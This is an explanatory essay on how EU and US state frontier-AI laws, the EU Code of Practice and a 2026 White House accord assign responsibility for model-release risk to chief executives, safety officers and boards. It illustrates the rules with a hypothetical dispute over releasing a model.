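# How the law assigns responsibility for frontier AI risk to executives and boards

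## The rules and the company bodies they address

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the ones behind chatbots, coding tools and autonomous agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Since 2025, the European Union has begun to apply rules for these companies, and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. The rules require companies to assess and limit the severe risks of their models and, to differing degrees, to organise themselves to do this work. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House with a similar aim.

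For all of these texts, the practical question is who decides when people inside a company disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and whether the new rules change that. Answering it requires some company law, because the rules apply to companies whose owners, board and chief executive already have established powers.

### Shareholders, boards and chief executives

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, usually with one vote per share, though some founders hold shares that carry more votes. Delaware's corporate statute, which governs most large US companies, puts the business under the board's direction. Boards meet only a few times a year, so they appoint a chief executive to run the company from day to day and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other senior managers, such as the chief financial officer or the general counsel (the company's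 top lawyer), are its officers. An officer's authority comes from the board or the chief executive, and whoever gave it can normally take it back.

A US company has a single board. The chief executive usually sits on it and sometimes chairs it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair, and he controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who want to remove him.

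German stock corporations have two boards, and nobody may sit on both. The management board runs the company. The supervisory board appoints the managers, oversees them and can remove them for good cause. It may not take over the running of the business, but certain kinds of transaction need its consent. Other countries, including France, let a company choose between one board and two. EU legislation uses the term "management body" to cover both the people who direct a company and the people who supervise them, whether they sit on one board or two. Running the company is the executive function, and overseeing its managers is the supervisory function. A US chief executive with a board seat takes part in both.

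A hypothetical case helps test the rules. A large developer has finished training a model. Its head of safety reports that the model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help, and that the safeguards against such use fail too often. The chief executive reads the same results, considers the risk tolerable, and wants to release the model in two weeks, ahead of a competitor.

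If the head of safety objects to a release that the chief executive wants, the chief executive will probably prevail under ordinary company law. The head of safety works for the chief executive, who can overrule the objection. The board could stop the release, since the chief executive's authority comes from the board, but no general rule requires a chief executive to bring a product launch to the board. A German supervisory board could add such releases to its list of transactions that need its consent. A US board could adopt a similar policy if it acted before the release and the chief executive did not control the board.

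### Two definitions of severe risk

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model.

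The US states use the term catastrophic risk, and their definition is much more like a checklist. California's version, in the text of the state's SB 53 that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

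- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

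A cyberattack counts in California only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human hacker cause $2 billion in damage seems to fall outside that item of the list. In the disputed release, the head of safety would have to argue that the model is dangerous because of what it does on its own. The argument would be easier to make in Europe, because the EU's code of practice for these models, introduced below, names cyber offence among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The code also names weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. The Californian list has no counterpart to harmful manipulation.

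### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date.

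The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

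Article 55 is short and leaves room for doubt about what counts as enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives companies an answer. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") sets out how a developer of a model with systemic risk should identify, assess and limit that risk, and who in the company should hold each of four kinds of responsibility for it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. The Code has no fines of its own, but the Commission can fine breaches of the Act, and Article 101 requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

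Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all three chapters of the code of practice, as have some smaller firms to which the safety chapter may never apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Star, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign any of it. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Meta is still bound by Article 55 and has to satisfy the Commission by other means. Commission guidelines of July 2025 suggest that companies that have not signed compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps.

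### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days and making no materially false statements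 about catastrophic risk.

The penalty clause, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Some accounts still give a higher figure, such as the United States Studies Centre's, which has fines of up to US$10 million for repeated violations. That figure probably comes from an earlier draft, since a California State Assembly committee analysis lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the bill's amendments.

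New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) has caused similar confusion, because the legislature passed one version and then amended it in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a test based on computing power with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. The state's Attorney General can now seek up to $1 million for a first violation, where the earlier version allowed $10 million, and up to $3 million for a later one, where it allowed $30 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 53, it creates a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that this office can make rules,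 so New York could add detail, perhaps on internal governance too, without new legislation.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers start then, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act, and Latham & Watkins (2026) give the same maximum penalties as in New York, $1 million and then $3 million.

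Lawyers disagree about whether the three acts form a de facto national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine) or an emerging patchwork (Levi and colleagues). The acts have converged enough on scope and penalties that the first description seems better, though the Illinois audit is a real difference. Congress could also displace all three. The White House has proposed that federal law override state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the proposal as not enacted in July 2026.

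A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer that just qualifies as large, and a negligible share for the biggest. The fine alone would be unlikely to make a chief executive delay a release worth hundreds of millions. A company might still fear a lawsuit from an Attorney General because of the publicity and the documents that would come out in court.

### The White House Accord

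On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* names them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their companies are to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

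Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. The text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has thus accepted the Code but not the accord, while Meta has done the reverse.

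| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The Code | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | Signatories | On signing | European Commission, through the Act | None of its own |
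| California SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
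| White House Accord | Promise | Six signatory companies | 29 September 2026 | None | None |

### Where boards appear in these texts

The AI Act contains almost nothing about company boards. The "Board" in its text is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a committee of member state representatives. The closest provision is Article 17, which requires an "accountability framework" setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but it applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 contains no similar requirement. Kaplan's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act therefore has some basis with regard to company organisation. The Commission would presumably answer that a company cannot reliably assess and mitigate systemic risk unless someone there is responsible for doing so.

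SB 53 comes a little closer, because it requires a large developer's framework to describe its "internal governance practices" and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. The act doesn't specify who makes that decision, so a company could comply by writing that its chief executive does. The act's whistleblower provisions require a large developer to share employees' anonymous reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors every quarter. In the invented case, the head of safety's warning might reach the board this way, quite possibly after the release. New York's March 2026 amendment, by contrast, dropped a requirement to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. In Illinois, the framework must also address internal governance, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

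The Code and the Accord assign tasks to boards more clearly than the other texts do, but companies don't have to sign either one.

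## What it takes for a rule to constrain a chief executive

Suppose a company's framework requires its model's safeguards to stop at least 95% of attempted misuses in testing. After a round of fixes, the latest result is 93%. The launch is a week away, and a rival released its own model yesterday. The head of safety wants to delay. The chief executive wants to ship, arguing that the test is noisy, that two percentage points make no practical difference, and that the rival's model is no safer.

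A rule constrains a chief executive if it would stop or delay at least some releases that the chief executive wants, whether or not the chief executive is right to want them. A rule that adds paperwork but lets every such release go ahead as before does not constrain the chief executive.

### Discretion

Constraint means less discretion, but "discretion" has several meanings. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three of them when he wrote about judges, and course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate them with a sergeant and an umpire. A sergeant ordered to pick the most experienced soldiers has discretion in a weak sense, because applying the order's standard takes judgement. A baseball umpire who rules that a runner reached second base in time has discretion in a different weak sense, because nobody can overturn the ruling. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has strong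 discretion, because the order sets no standard for choosing them. Other people can still call the choice foolish or unfair, but not a breach of the order.

A chief executive whose company has no release criteria has strong discretion over releases, meaning that no set standard governs the decision, and usually has the final say as well. The 95% criterion removes the strong discretion, at least on paper. But the chief executive keeps the final say if they also decide whether 93% is close enough, and regains strong discretion if they can lower the criterion to 90% on the eve of the launch. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish such a change, so the company could announce it after the launch.

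### Decision rights, tasks, accountability and liability

"The safety officer is responsible for the release" could mean four different things, and a rule can assign any of them without the others.

Making an officer responsible for a model's release could mean giving the officer the decision right, the power to settle whether the company releases it. Shareholders of a Delaware company have a similar right, because most mergers can't go ahead unless they vote to approve them. An ordinary shareholder doesn't have to work on the merger, explain the vote to anyone or face a penalty if the merger goes badly.

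Making an officer responsible for safety could mean giving them a task, such as running the tests. The US sentencing guidelines for organisations offer lower fines to convicted companies that have effective compliance programmes. One condition, according to the law professor Kimberly Krawiec in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), is that specific senior staff oversee compliance. This condition doesn't give those staff the power to stop a deal, and the company pays the fine.

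A third possibility is accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A British minister answers to Parliament for a civil servant's mistake and can lose the job over it, even without having made the decision or broken any law. A company that publishes its framework is transparent, but it isn't accountable in this sense if nobody can question it about the framework.

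Finally, the officer might be liable, meaning exposed to a legal penalty or damages. Someone can be liable without having decided anything. For example, a US employer can be liable for a supervisor's harassment of a subordinate even if nobody in senior management knew of it.

In the disputed release, a rule could assign testing to the head of safety, make the company liable for harm and require the chief executive to explain the release to the board a month later. The chief executive would still decide whether to release, and such duties can change that decision only if the chief executive expects the explanation or the penalty to have bad consequences.

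### Five questions to ask of a rule

An override, in what follows, is a release that goes ahead despite a missed criterion or the head of safety's objection.

1. Must someone other than the chief executive agree to the release? A duty to consult doesn't count, because the chief executive can listen politely and ship.
2. Can the chief executive remove or underpay that person? Few people will use a veto if it costs them their job or their bonus.
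3. Does the standard come from outside the company? A company that wrote 95% can usually write 90%. If a regulator must approve the change, the answer lies somewhere in between.
4. Does an outsider, such as a regulator, an auditor or the public, learn of an override? It matters when they learn, since a report that arrives six months later can't stop anything.
5. Does an override cost anyone anything? The cost has to be large next to the value of shipping on time.

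A rule can constrain a chief executive in two separate ways, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. It can block a release by requiring the agreement of someone who is safe from retaliation by the chief executive. It can also deter a release, but only if all three of these are present: an outside standard, an outsider who discovers the breach, and a real penalty. Even a large fine does little to deter a release if nobody discovers the breach.

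One British government rule constrains ministers through publicity. The senior civil servant who answers to Parliament for a department's spending can object that a project is poor value. The minister can always overrule the objection, but must do so in a written order. The order goes to the state's chief auditor, and the government normally publishes it.

Ordinary company law lets the chief executive overrule or dismiss the head of safety, and it does no better on the last three questions. The company set the 95% figure itself. Outsiders learn of the override only if somebody tells them, and the override carries no penalty unless the model later does harm.

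### The case that process rules merely ratify

Most of the new AI rules regulate process and don't ban models above some fixed level of danger. Older process rules, mainly in employment and corporate crime, have attracted a good deal of scepticism. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance, on which organisations respond to vague law by creating structures that signal attention to it. Krawiec's term for compliance of this sort is "cosmetic". Together, their work supports the following argument:

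1. The law sets a vague goal and leaves companies to work out what meets it.
2. Companies and their advisers work it out in ways that suit them.
3. The resulting policies, offices and procedures seldom change what managers decide.
4. Courts and regulators accept the structures as compliance anyway, because a policy is easier to see than its effects.
5. The chief executive therefore decides as before, and has better legal protection.

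In 1992, Edelman started from the US Civil Rights Act, which outlawed discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to decide what the word meant in practice (Talking About Organizations, *Organizations and Law*). A legal duty to keep the risks of a new technology "acceptable" would leave at least as much to decide.

Krawiec's history of the sentencing guidelines shows how companies fill such gaps. In the mid-1980s, after a scandal over fraud and kickbacks, 55 defence contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and ethics officers, largely to fend off federal regulators. Their representatives then testified before the commission writing the guidelines. Early drafts gave companies no credit for compliance programmes, but business groups lobbied hard for it. The final guidelines of 1991 let an effective programme cut a fine by up to 60%, on terms that closely resembled the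 contractors' own. AI developers also published safety frameworks before any law required them. A rule that borrows from industry can still work, so this history is stronger evidence that companies fill the gaps than that compliance structures change nothing.

Krawiec found only three large studies of whether programmes like those in the guidelines deter lawbreaking, and none found that they did. The latest, by Marie McKendall and colleagues, compared companies' programmes with their workplace-safety violations. Companies with stronger programmes tended to have more wilful and repeated violations, though they may have built up their programmes because they were already in trouble. The study also left out the element closest to the AI rules, a specific person in charge of the programme, so it doesn't show whether a named safety officer makes a difference.

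Evidence from employment research is more mixed. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews studies in which employers set up equal-opportunity offices but gave them no real authority to change how the organisation behaved. It also reports that agreements with a federal agency that contained goals and timetables did raise the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. This fits the deterrence route, since an outside agency held the company to a target the agency could check.

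The best evidence concerns the courts. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied a representative sample of federal discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act. Over time, judges increasingly treated an employer's structures, such as complaint procedures, as a sign that it had not discriminated, without asking whether they worked. Judges did this most readily when they had to infer the employer's intent. Using the same data, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way. In one appeal that Krawiec cites, an employer won because it had an anti-harassment policy, a two-hour training session and a complaint procedure that the employee had not used.

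A judge who already favours the employer might cite its policies to support the result, so the correlation doesn't prove that the policies won the case. The two studies also share authors and data. Still, a regulator asking whether a chief executive weighed a risk honestly faces much the same difficulty as a judge looking for intent, and would have the same temptation to look at the paperwork instead.

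### The case for regulating management

Governments can have reasons other than weakness towards industry for choosing process rules. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), compare three ways to regulate: prescribing a technology, limiting the harmful result, and requiring companies to plan how they will prevent it. Prescribing a technology works best when companies are alike and their methods are stable. A limit works only if government can measure the result cheaply. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer favour planning requirements, because companies know most about their own risks and can adapt their precautions faster than a regulator can rewrite a rule. Frontier AI fits this description rather well, because its methods change every few months and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures emissions from a chimney.

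Their model also shows when a planning requirement will fail. Let M be the company's net gain from carrying out its plan, and P the penalty it expects for making a plan and then ignoring it. A company that cares only about money carries out the plan if M is greater than −P, meaning that any loss from carrying it out is smaller than the expected penalty. If M is positive, government only has to make the company plan, because the company will then gain by following through.

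In the disputed release, M is negative because delay would cost the company more than it would save, before any penalty. Suppose a delay would cost $50 million in sales and save an expected $10 million in damage to the company's reputation, so M is −$40 million. A certain penalty of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would still leave shipping $39 million cheaper than waiting. If the override broke the EU's AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A 10% chance of that maximum is an expected penalty of €60 million, which would make delay the cheaper choice.

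Heavier penalties can lead companies to promise less. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies have an incentive to write plans that are cheap to carry out. A developer that expects regulators to hold it to 95% may promise 85% instead.

Evidence from other industries on rules that require companies to plan is encouraging but uneven. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, though not to carry the plans out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87%, but many neighbouring states without such a law also cut emissions by more than the national average. In meat and poultry plants, *Salmonella* became roughly 10 to 60% less common, depending on the product, after the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required hazard plans. Yet when the department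 examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44. It had also set limits on *Salmonella* itself, so the decline can't be credited to the plans alone. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such methods deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

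Written procedures may also strengthen the people inside a company who object. Under the 95% criterion, a chief executive who overrules the head of safety has to explain an exception, perhaps in writing, instead of just offering a different opinion. The general counsel may then start to worry about how the explanation would read in court. However, when Susan Silbey and a co-author observed safety practices at several sites, they found that people inside organisations saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending partly on their expertise and authority.

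Fear of litigation can also make records less useful. After managers' remarks in diversity training became evidence in discrimination cases, lawyers advised companies to keep frank discussion out of the sessions, according to Krawiec. Lawyers could give the head of safety at an AI company similar advice about what to put in an email.

### What would test the argument

We can tell from the text of the AI rules whether they are vague and whether they give anyone besides the chief executive the right to make a decision. The other premises of the ratification argument are empirical.

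Comparing successive versions of developers' frameworks can show whether developers fill the gaps to suit themselves. The argument that they do would gain support if criteria became looser once a rule made them binding, or changed shortly before the release of a model that would have failed them.

It is harder to find out whether the structures change decisions. The useful records, which are internal, would show how many models missed a criterion, how many of those the company delayed, and what happened to the people who objected. A count of refusals could mislead, because a chief executive who expects a refusal may never ask. It would be better to compare a company's decisions before and after it gives its head of safety a veto, or takes one away, but there are so few frontier developers that this would yield only a handful of cases.

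The claim about regulators can be tested as they open and close investigations. The European Commission oversees far fewer companies than the federal courts do and can run its own evaluations of a model, so it has less excuse for relying on paperwork, but it will need the expertise to go beyond it. USDA inspectors were present at every meat plant but could judge only whether a plant followed its hazard plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans themselves.

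## The management body in the EU Code

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who is responsible for systemic risk inside a company. A signatory must define clear responsibilities for managing the risk (Measure 8.1), give enough resources to the people who hold them (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires the signatory to describe the division of responsibilities in its Framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days after the company approves it.

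The Code assigns several of the responsibilities to the management body, in either its executive or its supervisory function. A German company has a separate board for each function. The term is harder to apply to a US company, because most of its senior executives don't sit on the board. But the Code's examples of people in the executive function include a head of research, a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". "Management body" must therefore cover senior managers who aren't directors, or few US developers could use these clauses.

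### Four responsibilities, five levels

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities:

- oversight of the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves, running those processes and handling serious incidents;
- support and monitoring, which means helping with the processes and keeping watch over them;
- assurance, which means telling the supervisory function, or another suitable independent body, whether the processes are adequate.

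The company divides these responsibilities among five levels. The supervisory function or "another suitable independent body", such as a council, is at the top, followed by the executive function and then the operational teams. The last two levels apply only if the company has them: internal assurance providers, such as an audit department, and external ones, such as an outside auditor.

A company can't leave out any of the four responsibilities. The measure introduces them with the word "includes", and under the Code's glossary, "including" and its variants introduce a minimum list. The company has more freedom over the levels, because it allocates the responsibilities "as suitable for" its governance structure and complexity.

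In the disputed release, the head of product would own the risk and the head of safety would monitor it. An internal auditor would check whether the safeguard test works and whether the company kept to the 95% criterion in earlier releases. A board committee would oversee the arrangement, perhaps by reviewing it every quarter. The committee is responsible for processes and measures, so it could do its job without discussing whether to release this model.

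The head of product is responsible for the risk, even though that person gains most from a launch, because managers in that position know the model well and control the staff who can fix it. A head of product who isn't responsible for the risk can also treat safety as another department's problem.

These are mostly tasks, though they carry some accountability because the auditor reports to the supervisory function, which can question the executives. None of them includes the right to decide on the release.

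### When a company is presumed to comply

A company can meet Measure 8.1 in any way that makes responsibilities clear and suits its structure. The Code also offers a safe harbour, under which a company counts as complying if it meets four conditions. Lighter versions of these conditions apply to small and medium enterprises (SMEs) and to small mid-caps, the next size up.

| Responsibility | Larger companies | SMEs and small mid-caps |
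|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Can rest primarily with one member of the supervisory function |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the business that may create the risk, such as research or product, with lower-level duties for operational managers | The same |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who is not also responsible for that business | At least one executive, with no stated separation from that business |
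| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and, as appropriate, external assurance | The supervisory function periodically assesses the processes itself, for example by approving the Framework assessment |

The only outright prohibition in Commitment 8 is that the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for" core business that may produce systemic risk. Because this rule is part of the safe harbour, a company could in principle combine the two jobs and argue that its arrangement is still clear and suitable. Most legal departments would rather follow the rule than have to persuade the AI Office of that.

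Meeting the four conditions doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. But according to the objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Both can be true if the Commission can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a company filled all four roles and then ignored the people in them.

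### Small firms

The lighter rules for SMEs could cover a well-funded frontier developer, even though today's leading developers are large. The Code doesn't set its own size thresholds. The EU usually defines an SME as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in annual turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets. A laboratory with 100 staff, billions of euros from investors and almost no revenue could qualify, because it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. Its head of research could then also serve as the monitor.

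In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote it say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic risk rules. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they ask the Commission to update the threshold. Unless it does, the rules will cover more small companies, including more with no executive whose job is separate from building the product.

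The exemptions are defensible because a company of 40 people may have only three executives, all of whom work on the model, and a separate audit department would be excessive. But the harm a model can do depends on its capabilities, and a company's headcount is a poor guide to those.

### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, management bodies must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. The resources must include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. This list is also a minimum, so a company can't give its head of safety a large team but no computing power to run tests.

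The list includes computing power because testers may have to run a model thousands of times, or retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and they compete with product teams for the same chips. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of a safety team at OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

Measure 8.2 doesn't specify what level of resources is enough. The Code's appendix on model evaluations is a little more specific. It requires adequate computing budgets and staffing for evaluation teams, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. In the disputed release, the chief executive wants to launch in a week. If the latest fixes call for a new full evaluation, the head of safety can point out that 20 business days is four weeks. This is probably a stronger argument for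 delay than anything in Commitment 8.

The oversight committee holds a responsibility under Measure 8.1, so it is also entitled to appropriate resources, including information. The measure doesn't list the documents the committee must see. The chief executive belongs to the management body that oversees the allocation of resources, so a chief executive who wants to cut the testing budget is also one of the people meant to check that the budget is adequate.

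Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture (the habits and incentives that affect how staff treat risk) and to take appropriate measures to ensure that people with assigned responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to risk. The Code gives seven examples of a healthy culture, including that leaders explain the Framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and the staff who assess risk have enough independence and no incentive to take excessive risks. Other examples are that anonymous surveys find employees comfortable raising concerns, the company acts on internal reports, and it reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.

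The last example is that the company doesn't dismiss or otherwise retaliate against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. This wording doesn't cover a head of safety who objects only inside the company. The examples about challenge and internal reports do cover that objection, but they are indicators, so a company can miss one without automatically breaking the measure. The chairs describe whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law and recommend that the AI Office open a dedicated channel for AI disclosures.

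### Banking law and the three lines

Most of this vocabulary is older than the Code. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, says that the term "management body" follows established usage and gives Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as an example.

Banking law had used the term earlier. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 defines a bank's management body as the body or bodies empowered to set its "strategy, objectives and overall direction" and to oversee management's decisions. The Code's glossary uses almost the same words. The directive also distinguishes the body's supervisory function, because banks have one board in some member states and two in others. Lawmakers could cover both structures by writing rules for the function, without forcing any country to change its company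 law.

The division of roles comes from the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the managers who deliver the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line is the specialists in risk or compliance who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is the internal auditors, who report to the board and are independent of management. The second draft refers to the model by name, and the final Code's owners, monitors and assurance providers correspond to its three lines. The model places the board above all three, and the board has the responsibility the Code calls oversight.

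Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, had already proposed this for AI developers. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he put research and product teams on the first line, functions such as risk management on the second and internal audit on the third. He argued that this structure could expose risks that nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. His later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), argues for the third line in more detail. A board that relies on the chief executive for information may not know how dangerous an AI model is, or how poorly the company tests it, and internal auditors can tell the board directly. Schuett also concedes that auditors add friction, that they can lose their independence to senior management, and that their value depends on whether they can recognise bad practice.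 This last problem is serious in AI because experts still disagree about what makes a good safety test.

Banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, which is a reason not to expect too much of the model. The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The Commission found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and compliance officers had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. These banks may have applied the model badly, but a rule for AI companies has to work with companies that will apply it badly too.

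### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). It covered company organisation only briefly. DLA Piper (2024) summarises that part as a commitment to take ownership of systemic risk at all levels, including the executive and the board. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* includes the allocation of responsibility and resources to executives among its examples.

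The second draft, of 19 December, was much more specific. It gave "potential key performance indicators" for some of its commitments, including the one on responsibilities. Larger companies would appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent with a well-staffed risk function, and an internal audit team would report directly to an audit or risk committee or a similar group. The draft also included numerical targets for resources, such as spending 10% of all internal research hours on exploratory safety research.

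Some companies and other participants found this too prescriptive, partly because they took the KPIs to be compulsory. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, the drafters replied that they had not intended this, removed the KPIs and created the safe harbour. In this version, a company could qualify for the safe harbour either by assigning the four roles as described or by following one of several general standards, such as the Three Lines Model itself or the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

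| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Chief risk officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk function | One executive with no risky core business, and a central risk function as appropriate | At least one executive with no risky core business |
| Overseer | Part of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee | A specific committee of the supervisory function | Such a committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies |
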